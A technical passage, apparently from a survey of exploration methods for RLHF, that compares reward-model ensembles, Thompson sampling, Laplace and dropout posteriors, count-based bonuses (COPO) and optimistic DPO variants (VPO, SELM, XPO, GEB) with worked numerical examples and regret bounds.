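- a prior network with two hidden layers of 256 units, whose random weights never change
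- a differential network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which learns from the labels.

By their account, all these networks together add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

After each batch of labels, the backbone and the point-estimate head are trained together. The backbone is then frozen, and each differential network is trained separately on the same labels. Training the ensemble therefore never changes the embedding, although the ensemble influences which responses annotators compare. The embedding still changes as the backbone learns, so a prior network's output for a given response can drift even though its own weights are fixed.

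Liu and colleagues' practical system, SEA (sample-efficient alignment), keeps the reward model's backbone frozen. The backbone is a pretrained transformer with 0.4 billion parameters, separate from the policy. The penalty in their printed loss has a minus sign, which would push the heads away from their initial weights. The accompanying text describes the opposite, so the sign is probably a typo.

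| System | Backbone | Ensemble | What keeps members different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Gemini Nano, frozen | 10 heads, two layers of 128 | Pull toward initial weights |
| Liu and colleagues (SEA) | 0.4-billion-parameter transformer, frozen | 20 heads, two layers of 128 | Pull toward initial weights |
| Asghari and colleagues | 9-billion-parameter Gemma, trained through the point estimate | 100 differential networks, two layers of 1,024 | 100 fixed prior networks, two layers of 256 |

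In all three systems, every head receives the same embedding, so the ensemble can't represent uncertainty about differences that the embedding leaves out. Suppose one answer cites a real source, another cites an invented one, and the backbone gives both nearly the same embedding. Every head then gives them nearly the same reward, and the ensemble shows almost no uncertainty about which is better. Only a trainable backbone can learn to separate the two answers, and only from comparisons in which the difference matters. The ensemble's uncertainty gives no reason to choose those comparisons. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

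Osband and colleagues proposed the epinet in 2021 as an alternative to separate ensemble members. An epinet is a small network that takes the embedding and a random vector $z$ as input. The model adds the outputs of the epinet's trained part and fixed prior part to the ordinary prediction. Since $z$ can take any value, the model can produce any number of different functions. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 full networks, with fewer parameters than two of them. The saving in parameters would be smaller in reward modelling, where the ensemble members are already small heads. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) applies the epinet to Thompson sampling, using simple networks rather than language models.

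### SEA's practical algorithm

SEA processes each prompt as follows.

1. The current policy generates 20 candidate responses.
2. SEA picks one of the 20 heads at random. The candidate that this head scores highest becomes the first response.
3. SEA chooses the second response by the ideal algorithm's rules, with heads in place of posterior draws. It redraws for live users and uses variance selection for paid annotators.
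4. With probability $\gamma$, an annotator labels the pair and SEA stores the label. Otherwise, a randomly chosen head supplies the label. $\gamma$ is 1 for the first 1,000 samples and 0.7 after that.
5. SEA trains every head on stored annotator labels only.
6. It trains the policy with DPO or a similar method, using labels from both sources.

Step 1 searches 20 candidate texts instead of all possible texts. If the policy gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, that kind has an 18% chance of appearing at least once among the 20 candidates. If the policy gives it 0.1% of the time, the chance is 2%. With the 100 candidates that Dwaracherla and colleagues use, the chances are 63% and 10%.

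The way a system samples text can make unusual answers even rarer. SEA samples at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability toward likely tokens. In a choice between two tokens, for example, this reduces a 1% chance to about 0.14%. Asghari and colleagues allow only the five most probable tokens at each step, so an answer that needs any other token at some step can never appear.

Liu and colleagues point out that training SEA's policy only on annotator labels can average out the differences between the heads. A head might favour a kind of response that the policy has almost stopped producing, so none of the 20 candidates would be of that kind. The labels from heads in step 4 are meant to keep the policy producing responses that individual heads rate highly.

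That remedy is probably only partial, because a single policy must learn from all 20 heads. If the heads split evenly between two responses, their labels also split about evenly, and the policy keeps producing both. But if one head prefers the first response and the other 19 prefer the second, all by a wide margin, the first wins only about 5% of these labels, and training makes it rarer. Thompson sampling would still pick that one head in one round out of 20.

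Labels from the reward model's heads also pass its errors on to the policy. SEA limits the damage by keeping these labels out of the reward model's training data, so the heads aren't trained on their own mistakes.

A smaller approximation is that SEA keeps its heads fixed while it chooses each batch of 128 pairs, whereas the ideal algorithm updates the posterior after every label.

### Training the policy to sample like Thompson

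Menet and colleagues avoid the search in a different way, by training the language model to produce each response with roughly the posterior probability that it is best. Each generated response then serves as a Thompson sample, with no need to draw a reward function or rank candidates. They train the policy to maximise

$$\mathcal{V}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\mu_y + \sigma_y \sqrt{-2 \ln \pi(y)}\Big],$$

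where $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y$ are the posterior mean and standard deviation of the response's reward. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it is larger for responses that the policy rarely produces. Thompson sampling and optimism are therefore closer than they first appear, since a policy that maximises an optimistic objective can approximate Thompson sampling's choices.

For the three responses in the previous section's example, the optimal policy under this objective produces A about 52% of the time and B about 48%. Exact Thompson sampling picks A 63% of the time and B 37%, so the approximation explores B somewhat more.

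Their regret bound includes a term for each round in which the policy falls short of this objective's maximum. If the shortfall never shrinks, the sum of these terms grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They therefore start with a pretrained model that already produces sensible responses and change it cautiously.

Menet and colleagues tested the method on refining answers to frequently asked questions, finding heat-stable proteins and designing quantum circuits. Each trial produced a numerical score, and they modelled the scores with a Gaussian process, which provides $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y$ directly. Preference labels would need a different reward model. Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so the objective would need a way to handle it.

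### Other ways to approximate the posterior

The Laplace approximation starts with one trained reward model and estimates how far its weights could move before they fit the labels noticeably worse. It treats the posterior as a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with a covariance that comes from the curvature of the loss there. For a linear head on a frozen backbone, the inverse covariance is

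$$H = \frac{1}{\tau^2} I + \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the prior variance, $d_i$ is the difference between the two embeddings in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the first response wins. An even comparison has a factor of 0.25, while one with a 95% favourite has a factor of about 0.05 and reduces uncertainty much less. Directions that no comparison has tested keep their prior variance.

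*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies this method to a head with about 512 parameters, whose matrix has only about 262,000 entries, and uses the resulting uncertainty to choose queries. Thompson sampling can draw as many reward functions as it needs from the normal distribution over weights, whereas a small ensemble provides only a few. However, the draws all stay near a single solution, and a last-layer version misses whatever the frozen backbone fails to represent.

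*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a transformer's layers. Adapters can represent uncertainty about how the network processes text as well as how the last layer scores it. Other researchers train an ensemble of adapters. Each adapter needs its own pass through the backbone, while an ensemble of heads can share a single pass.

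Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, and some researchers leave it on after training and treat each random pattern as a posterior draw. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved that duplicating the whole dataset doesn't change the spread of these predictions. Dropout at a fixed rate therefore gives the same spread for ten comparisons as for the same ten repeated a thousand times. In Thompson sampling, this could keep the learner exploring long after the labels had made clear which response is better.

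Langevin sampling adds random noise to each training step, so that the weights move through the posterior instead of settling at one point. Such methods can recover the exact posterior if they run long enough, but Osband and colleagues considered them too computationally demanding for large models. Langevin sampling would be more realistic for small heads on a frozen backbone.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead uses a reward model that infers a posterior from a few demonstrations in its input.

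### Calibration on unfamiliar responses

*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares ensembles with Laplace approximations. It tests whether a reward model is calibrated, meaning that responses to which it gives a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time. It also tests upper and lower bounds on that chance. Bounds of 0% and 100% are never wrong but are uninformative, so the ranking of methods rewards confident, correct predictions as well as calibration.

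The bounds combine the highest plausible reward for one response with the lowest for the other, which can greatly exaggerate the uncertainty. In the earlier example, where the common shift has a standard deviation of 5, bounds of one standard deviation on each reward put A's chance of beating B anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100%, while bounds of one standard deviation on the difference between the rewards put it between 40% and 69%. *RewardUQ* discourages common shifts in its head ensembles by adding a penalty on the sum of the two rewards in each training pair. Thompson sampling doesn't need this penalty because common shifts don't affect it.

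The experiments suggest that the model's size and initialization affect performance most. Most earlier work started from general pretrained language models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling would have been better. If so, a better starting model might improve exploration more than a more elaborate ensemble.

Average calibration doesn't show how well a method works on unfamiliar responses, which matter most for exploration. If 1% of test pairs contain an unfamiliar kind of answer, predictions that are wrong by 40 percentage points on those pairs add at most 0.4 points to the average error. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* warns that standard reward models can be overconfident on such responses. It subtracts a penalty from the reward when the estimate is uncertain, so that the policy avoids those responses, whereas an exploration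 method uses the same uncertainty estimate to seek them out.

If one ensemble member overestimates the reward of an unfamiliar response, Thompson sampling may select that response, and the resulting label helps correct the error. If every member underestimates the reward, Thompson sampling will not select it as the first response, and the error can persist.

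## How do count-based and other optimistic bonuses work?

An optimistic bonus adds reward to responses with little data. This guards against lasting underestimates of a good kind of answer. If the bonus is large enough, the policy produces the underestimated answer anyway, and an annotator compares it with another response. The bonus shrinks as labels accumulate, so an answer that turns out to be poor loses its advantage.

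A count-based bonus depends on how many times the pair $(x,y)$ has appeared in the data. If the count is $N(x,y)$, the bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is a positive constant that keeps the bonus finite when the count is zero. With $\lambda = 1$ and a constant of proportionality of 1, the bonus is 1 for a new pair, 0.5 after three appearances and 0.1 after 99. The formula uses a square root because the standard error of an average of $N$ noisy measurements shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

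Bai and colleagues call their algorithm COPO, for count-based online preference optimization. They derive an upper confidence bound for a simple kind of reward function, then argue that the bound turns into a count in a special case.

### A confidence bound on a linear reward

The derivation assumes that the reward is linear, $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$. Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of $k$ features of the prompt and response, such as a language model's embedding, and $\theta$ is an unknown list of weights whose length is at most $B$. The estimate $\hat\theta$ is the one that makes the observed winners most probable. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two feature lists in comparison $i$, the matrix

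$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^\top$$

records which directions the $n$ comparisons have tested.

An earlier theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights $\theta^*$ satisfy

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le \xi, \qquad \xi = C\sqrt{\frac{k+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2},$$

where $\|v\|_M = \sqrt{v^\top M v}$ and $C$ is a constant. The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around the estimate, which is narrow in well-tested directions and wide in untested ones. The factor $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic function at a reward difference of $B$. It is 0.045 for $B = 3$ and shrinks as $B$ grows, which loosens the bound.

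An optimistic learner scores each policy by the highest value that any weights in the ellipsoid would give it. Let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the average feature list of the policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, weights inside the ellipsoid can raise the policy's average reward by at most $\xi\,\|\bar\phi_\pi\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$, so the optimistic score is

$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + \xi\,\|\bar\phi_\pi\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

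where $J$ is the usual KL-penalised objective under the estimated reward.

Suppose again that the two features are politeness and worked examples. In every comparison so far, the two responses differed by 0.5 in politeness and not at all in worked examples, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma+\lambda I$ are then 0.26 for politeness and 0.01 for worked examples. A response that scores 0.5 on politeness and 0 on worked examples has a norm of about 1, while one with those scores swapped has a norm of 5, so its bonus is about five times as large.

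Some theoretical algorithms keep this explicit bonus. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), the learner fits a reward in each round, adds a confidence bonus to it and computes the optimal policy for the sum. It then compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The difficulty with language models is calculating a trustworthy confidence bound for a large neural network.

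### From the bound to a count

To get a count, Bai and colleagues turn to the tabular case, in which there are finitely many prompts and responses and every pair has a feature of its own. The feature list $\phi(x,y)$ has a 1 in that pair's position and 0 everywhere else, so $\theta$ is simply a list of rewards. They state that the norm then becomes an average of count bonuses:

$$\|\bar\phi_\pi\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right].$$

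The simplest case is a policy that always gives one response to one prompt. If the matrix had each prompt-response pair's count on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the norm for a pair with count $N$ would be exactly $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$.

COPO's final objective replaces $J(\pi)$ with the DPO loss and the factor $\xi$ with a hand-set weight $\alpha$:

$$\max_\pi\; -\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right].$$

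The first replacement relies on $J$ and the DPO loss having the same optimal policy, but adding a bonus to each can make their optimal policies differ. For example, $-z^2$ and $-100z^2$ both peak at zero, but adding $z$ moves the first peak to 0.5 and the second only to 0.005. So the choice of $\alpha$, rather than the confidence bound, determines how strongly COPO explores.

The bonus acts directly on the policy's probabilities. Suppose the policy assigns equal probability to two responses, with counts of 1 and 99, and $\lambda = 1$. Their bonuses are 0.71 and 0.10, and the average is 0.40. Since probabilities must sum to one, the bonus raises the probability of the first response, whose bonus is above the average, and lowers that of the second. A strong enough preference in the labels can still outweigh the bonus.

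### COPO's training loop

Each iteration of COPO has four steps.

1. Take the next portion of a stored preference dataset, in which every prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected response. The reference policy writes one new response to each prompt.
2. A ranking model orders the three responses. The best and the worst become the training pair.
3. Train the counter on responses that the previous iteration's policy generated.
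4. Update the policy with the objective above, then make it the reference policy for the next iteration.

Bai and colleagues ran three iterations. Because step 4 replaces the reference model, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its latest version rather than to the original model. Over several iterations, the policy can therefore move further from the original than the penalty in any one iteration would allow.

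Two features of this loop limit what the bonus can achieve. First, if the new response ranks between the two stored ones, it doesn't enter the training pair, so the policy learns nothing from the comparison. Second, each prompt belongs to only one portion of the dataset, so counts for its responses can't build up across iterations, and the counter is useful only if it generalises across prompts.

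### Counting responses that never repeat

Exact counts would be useless even if the prompts recurred, because a language model almost never writes the same long answer twice. Nearly every count would be zero or one. Reinforcement learning researchers had the same problem with video games, where an agent rarely sees exactly the same screen again. They introduced pseudo-counts, which estimate how often similar items have appeared.

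The first pseudo-counts came from density models, which assign a probability to every item. If one more training step on an item raises its probability a lot, the item must have been rare. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) argues that this approach places strict requirements on the density model and is sensitive to its architecture and learning rate. COPO uses the paper's alternative, the coin-flipping network.

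Each time an item appears, the method labels it +1 or −1 at random, with equal probability. A network learns to predict the label from the item's features by minimising squared error. For an item that has appeared $m$ times, the best prediction is the average of its $m$ labels. After one appearance, the average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. With more appearances, the positive and negative labels partly cancel, and the expected square of the average is $1/m$.

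With four appearances, there are 16 possible sequences of labels. Two, all +1 and all −1, give a squared average of 1. Eight have three labels of one sign and one of the other, which gives 1/4, and the remaining six give 0. The mean over all 16 is 1/4, and its square root, 1/2, is the bonus for a count of four when $\lambda$ is zero.

One coin gives a poor estimate, since the result can only be 0, 0.25 or 1. The method therefore flips many coins at each appearance and averages the squared outputs. With 20 coins, the standard deviation of the estimate in this example falls from 0.31 to 0.07.

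COPO's network has two small hidden layers, of 32 and 20 units, and takes the last hidden state of a frozen language model as input. When responses have nearly the same embedding, the network averages their labels together. For example, if two such kinds of answer have each appeared four times, the network averages all eight labels and gives both a bonus of about 0.35 instead of 0.5. The lower bonus is desirable if the answers are paraphrases, but not if they differ in quality. Reward-model ensembles on a frozen backbone have the same weakness.

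The squared-error loss also doesn't constrain the network's output for responses unlike anything in the training data, which matter most for exploration. An output of 1 in each position would correctly indicate that a response is novel, but an output near zero would wrongly indicate a very large count. A fixed random network added to the output, like the prior functions that some ensembles use, might prevent this.

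Even an accurate counter measures only how new a response is, not how good it is likely to be. When Bai and colleagues trained Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, responses got longer in the last iteration. They suggest that the bonus may be a cause, because longer texts can look new. An ensemble whose members all ignore length would have shown no uncertainty about length.

### Does the count measure uncertainty about the reward?

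The step from the confidence bound to the count has two problems that Bai and colleagues do not mention. Both follow from short calculations.

The first is that the left side of their equation is the norm of an average, while the right side is an average of norms. Suppose the matrix really did have counts on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the policy and the prompt distribution together give pair $i$ probability $p_i$, then

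$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{N_i+\lambda}} \;\le\; \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sqrt{N_i+\lambda}},$$

and the two sides are equal only when all the probability is on one pair. For the two equally likely responses with counts of 1 and 99, and $\lambda = 1$, the left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.40.

That difference is small, but it grows with the number of pairs. For 10,000 equally likely pairs with equal counts, the right side is 100 times the left. Adding separate bonuses treats every pair's estimate as too low at once, while the confidence bound accounts for how unlikely that is.

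This error is safe because a bonus above the upper bound is still optimistic, and a smaller $\alpha$ can partly compensate for it. For a single prompt, the bonus and the upper bound are both highest when the policy always gives the least-counted response. But the ratio between them changes as the policy concentrates on fewer responses, so no fixed $\alpha$ corrects the error throughout training.

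The second problem is more serious because it can make the bonus too small. Comparisons identify only differences between rewards, so Bai and colleagues build their matrix $\Sigma$ from feature differences. The matrix therefore has off-diagonal entries and doesn't reduce to a table of counts.

Suppose that, for one prompt, annotators compare A with B 100 times and C with D 100 times. Each response then has a count of 100 and, with $\lambda = 1$, a bonus of about 0.10. Yet nobody knows whether A is better than C. If we use the matrix of differences, without dividing by $n$, the uncertainty norm is 0.10 for A's reward minus B's but 1.00 for A's minus C's. Ten comparisons between A and C would reduce the second figure to 0.30. The count bonus doesn't reflect how valuable those ten comparisons are, because it is the same for all four responses beforehand and A's falls only from 0.100 to 0.095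 afterwards.

COPO's loop makes this problem less likely than it sounds, because the ranking model compares each new response with the two stored answers to the same prompt, which links the new response to the old ones. The problem would be worse in a system that compares two new responses each time.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also argues that optimistic methods need to account for reward differences. It proves that the way existing optimistic methods sample pairs can make exploration inefficient, and proposes an algorithm that targets uncertainty in the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy. Its analysis covers a bandit without prompts, so it doesn't establish how much this flaw affects a language model.

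### Bonuses that need no counter

A learner can also be optimistic without measuring uncertainty at all. The idea, which goes back at least to a 1982 paper by Kumar and Becker, is to look among the reward functions that fit the data well for one that promises a high reward. With $J^*(r)$ for the best value any policy can achieve under the reward function $r$, the learner picks

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r\; \mathcal{L}(r) - \alpha\, J^*(r),$$

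where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $r$ fits the labels. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents this as the common core of three methods known as VPO, SELM and XPO.

The labels limit how far optimism can raise the fitted reward. Suppose annotators have split their choices evenly between two equally good responses. Setting the first response's reward 0.5 above the second's adds 0.12 to the loss if there were four comparisons, and 3.1 if there were 100. The fitted reward can therefore rise further where comparisons are scarce. If nobody has compared a response with any other, its reward can rise without adding to the loss.

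However, the objective doesn't work with comparisons if taken literally, because adding the same constant to every response's reward raises $J^*$ without affecting the fit to the labels. The bonus could then grow without limit while the policy stayed the same. VPO, SELM and XPO address this in different ways but arrive at almost the same formula.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), fix the overall level of the rewards. They choose a calibration distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ over responses and require the average reward under it to be zero. Under a KL penalty, $J^*(r)$ is the average of $\beta \log Z(x)$ over prompts. Averaging DPO's formula for the reward over $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ gives

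$$0 = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + J^*(r).$$

The bonus is therefore minus $\beta$ times the average log-ratio on calibration responses. The reference policy's part of it is constant, so the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

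Minimising the loss fits the labels and lowers the probability of calibration responses, which leaves more probability for other responses. For offline training, Cen and colleagues reverse the sign of the calibration term, which makes the policy cautious.

The first test of VPO used a simulated problem with ten responses, whose rewards were drawn at random between 0 and 1. With a suitable $\alpha$, VPO had slightly higher regret than a learner without the bonus for the first 100 rounds and lower regret later, as one would expect if early exploration gives up some reward at first but leads to better choices later.

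SELM (*Self-Exploring Language Models*; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) removes the common shift by subtraction. Its bonus is the difference in reward between the best policy's response and a response from the reference policy, so any constant added to both rewards cancels. This gives the same term as VPO with the reference policy as the calibration distribution. SELM uses COPO's loop without the counter and also makes each iteration's policy the next reference, so the term discourages the policy from repeating what its previous version tended to write.

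XPO, from Xie and colleagues, derives a similar term from a value function. If $V^*(x)$ is the best KL-penalised value achievable on a prompt, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = r - V^*$ for every response. For fixed rewards, a lower $\log \pi^*$ on the reference policy's responses therefore implies a higher $V^*$, which is a more optimistic estimate for the prompt. With $\alpha = 0$, XPO is ordinary online DPO.

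| Method | Term added to the DPO loss | Responses compared in its language model version |
|---|---|---|
| COPO | $-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}\,\big]$ | One new, two stored |
| VPO | $\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}[\log\pi]$ | Two from the current policy |
| SELM | $\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi]$ | One new, two stored |
| XPO | $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi]$ | Two new |

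VPO, SELM and XPO need only the log-probabilities of text the system has already generated, so they add almost no computation. Bai and colleagues object that such methods mostly push the policy to differ from its earlier versions, without accounting for how certain the learned reward is for a particular response.

### What the shared term does to an untried response

We can make this objection more precise by working out which way the term in SELM and XPO pushes each response. This calculation doesn't come from either paper. Suppose the policy is a softmax over scores, with a separate adjustable score for each response. A gradient step that lowers $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi]$ then changes each response's score in proportion to $\pi(y) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$.

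When training starts, the policy equals the reference and the average push is zero, though a single sampled response still gets a random push downward. Once the labels have moved the policy, the term pushes it further in the same direction. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' reading of the gradient, that the term favours responses with a high implicit reward, which isn't the same as uncertainty.

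Suppose the reference policy gives a winner, a loser and an untried response probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Training on the labels has raised the winner's score by 1, lowered the loser's by 1 and left the untried response's score unchanged. The probabilities are now 0.76, 0.10 and 0.14. The untried response has become less likely only because the winner has taken a larger share, but the term now lowers its score in proportion to the 0.06 drop in its probability.

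A learner that takes small steps begins by lowering the untried response's score, but one that finds the exact optimum could raise it, as optimism requires. The bonus, divided by $\beta$, is 0.36 at this point. It would be 0.82 if the score fell by 3 and 1.06 if it rose by 3, so a learner that searched the whole range would raise the score. A neural network shares its weights across responses, so it could behave differently from both learners.

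The outcome also depends on the calibration distribution. If it contains only the rejected response, the three scores change in proportion to 0.76, −0.90 and 0.14, and the untried response gains. It is safer to make room for new answers by lowering the probability of known failures than by lowering that of whatever the reference policy usually writes.

### Can such a bonus fail to be optimistic?

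Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, make a stronger claim: under a KL penalty, the theoretical bonus behind these methods has no effect at all. Their proof begins with the closed form of the best achievable value,

$$J^*(r) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

They then replace $r$ with DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The inner average becomes the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1, so its logarithm is zero. The bonus therefore doesn't change which policies are optimal.

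The algebra is correct, but the replacement leaves out the $\beta\log Z(x)$ term of the reward. This term cancels in the DPO loss, which contains only differences between rewards, but it makes up the entire bonus. Omitting it causes another form of the common-shift problem, which Cen and colleagues had already identified and addressed with their calibration distribution. SELM's subtraction also addresses it, so the proof doesn't apply to the losses that VPO and SELM actually minimise.

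Li, Oh and Li accept that the implemented versions are effective, but credit this to adaptations and approximations that depart from the theory. They object that VPO's implementation uses rejected responses for calibration even though the average reward of those responses isn't zero. This objection isn't strong, because a suitable constant can make the average reward zero under any fixed distribution. A fairer objection is that the rejected responses change as the policy changes, whereas Cen and colleagues' derivation assumes a fixed distribution.

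The paper also finds that, under penalties other than the usual KL divergence, the bonus actively favours the reference policy. Under the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two policies, the bonus becomes $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$. This is SELM's term with its sign reversed, so it rewards the policy for staying close to the reference policy.

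This finding also depends on how we set the level of the rewards. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the new policy gives each half the time. The new policy's bonus in their formula is $-0.37\beta$, lower than the reference policy's bonus of zero. If we subtract the reference policy's average reward, as SELM does, the new policy's bonus becomes $+0.27\beta$. In general, the best achievable value minus the reference's average reward can't be negative, because a policy can always copy the reference and get that average with no penalty. Li, Oh and Li say that SELM's adaptation does not extend beyond the KL penalty, but by this argument its basic idea seems to, even if the formula becomes less simple.

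### The proposed remedy

To judge a bonus, Li, Oh and Li propose a condition: it should push a response's probability up more strongly, or down less strongly, the more rarely past policies have produced that response. They build the general exploratory bonus (GEB) to satisfy it. Under the usual KL penalty, their formula reduces, up to a constant, to

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[u(\pi(y\mid x))\big],$$

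where $u$ can be any function that decreases as the response becomes more likely, provided it stays above 1. Training adds this bonus with a positive weight. The authors test $u = 2-\pi$, $u = 1/\pi$ and a version based on the inverse hyperbolic tangent. Choosing $u = 1-\log\pi$ gives back the term in SELM and XPO. With a KL penalty, then, GEB is a family that contains the earlier methods and not a replacement for a broken one. It has more to add for other penalties, where it gives developers ready-made formulas.

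The size of the bonus depends heavily on the choice of $u$. If a response has 100 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$. When that probability doubles, the bonus $2-\pi$ barely changes, while $1/\pi$ falls by about $6\times10^{29}$, so an implementation has to control the scale, for instance by adjusting for length. In one experiment, Li, Oh and Li gave their three versions weights of 50, 0.05 and 0.000005. They also apply the bonus only to rejected responses, so that it doesn't make preferred answers less likely.

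In the reported experiments, models trained with GEB sampled more responses to which the reference policy gives a low probability, but variety changed little. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 27.0% with ordinary DPO and between 26.9% and 27.4% with the three versions of GEB.

Their condition depends on how often past policies would have produced a response, but in practice they use the reference policy's probability instead. A response can be improbable because nobody has tried it or because it is ungrammatical. Suppose two responses each have a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy, but annotators have compared only the first, 50 times. GEB, SELM and XPO have no term that distinguishes the two, although the DPO loss resists changes to the first. A bonus based on accurate counts would be about seven times as large for the second.

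## What do the theorems guarantee, and do they favour either method?

Theorists usually judge an exploration method by how fast its regret grows with the number of rounds, $T$. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the learner keeps losing as much per round as at the start. The average loss per round shrinks toward zero if regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, because four times as many rounds only double the total.

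By this measure, the theorems don't clearly favour either method. When rewards are linear in $d$ features and responses can have any features, Thompson sampling and optimistic methods both reach a rate of about $d\sqrt{T}$, and no method can do much better in the worst case. The results differ more in their assumptions and the constants that multiply the rate.

### Regret for one reward function or on average

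Frequentist regret is the expected regret when the true reward function is fixed and unknown. A frequentist bound has to hold for every function that the assumptions allow. Bayesian regret averages the same quantity over a prior $p_0$:

$$\text{Bayesian regret} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_* \sim p_0}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Regret}(T) \mid \theta_*\big].$$

Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, so it can be small even if the learner does very badly under some unlikely reward functions. In alignment, the prior mostly reflects how developers initialise the reward model, and nobody knows whether human preferences resemble a draw from it, so a frequentist bound is more reassuring.

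Li and colleagues report that Wu and Liu's double Thompson sampling has a regret bound of order $K^2 \log T$ for $K$ fixed actions. A logarithm grows more slowly than a square root, but the two kinds of bound are hard to compare because logarithmic bounds for fixed actions usually depend on how far apart the actions are. For example, RUCB, an optimistic algorithm from 2014, has a bound of order $K\log T/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best action and the second best, so reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the bound 100 times larger. RUCB's bound grows more slowly with $K$ than Wu and Liu's, but its proof relies on the assumption that one action beats all the others.

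### How standard Thompson sampling can explore too little

In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2021) constructed a simple problem in which standard Thompson sampling has high frequentist regret. The learner chooses one of two actions and sees a numerical reward. It starts with a uniform prior over $N$ reward functions, all of which give action 1 a reward of 0.5. The true function gives action 2 a reward of 1, while every other function gives it at most 0.4.

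The learner tries action 2 only if it draws the true function, which has probability $1/N$. Otherwise it tries action 1 and learns nothing, because all the functions make the same prediction for that action. The posterior therefore doesn't change. With 1,000 functions, the learner waits 1,000 rounds on average before it tries action 2, and loses 0.5 in each of them. More generally,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Regret}(T)\big] \ge 0.5\,T\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{T}.$$

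If $T = N$, the right-hand side is about $0.18\,T$.

The Bayesian regret in the same example is small. If the truth were a random draw from the 1,000 functions, the troublesome one would be true once in 1,000 times, so its loss of about 500 would add only 0.5 to the average.

For each past round, Zhang's version of the feel-good term multiplies a function's weight by $e^{\lambda f}$, where $\lambda$ is a setting and $f$ is the highest reward the function assigns to any action, up to a cap. In the example, $f$ is 1 for the true function and 0.5 for the others, so the true function's weight relative to theirs grows by a factor of $e^{0.5\lambda}$ per round, even though the observed rewards are uninformative.

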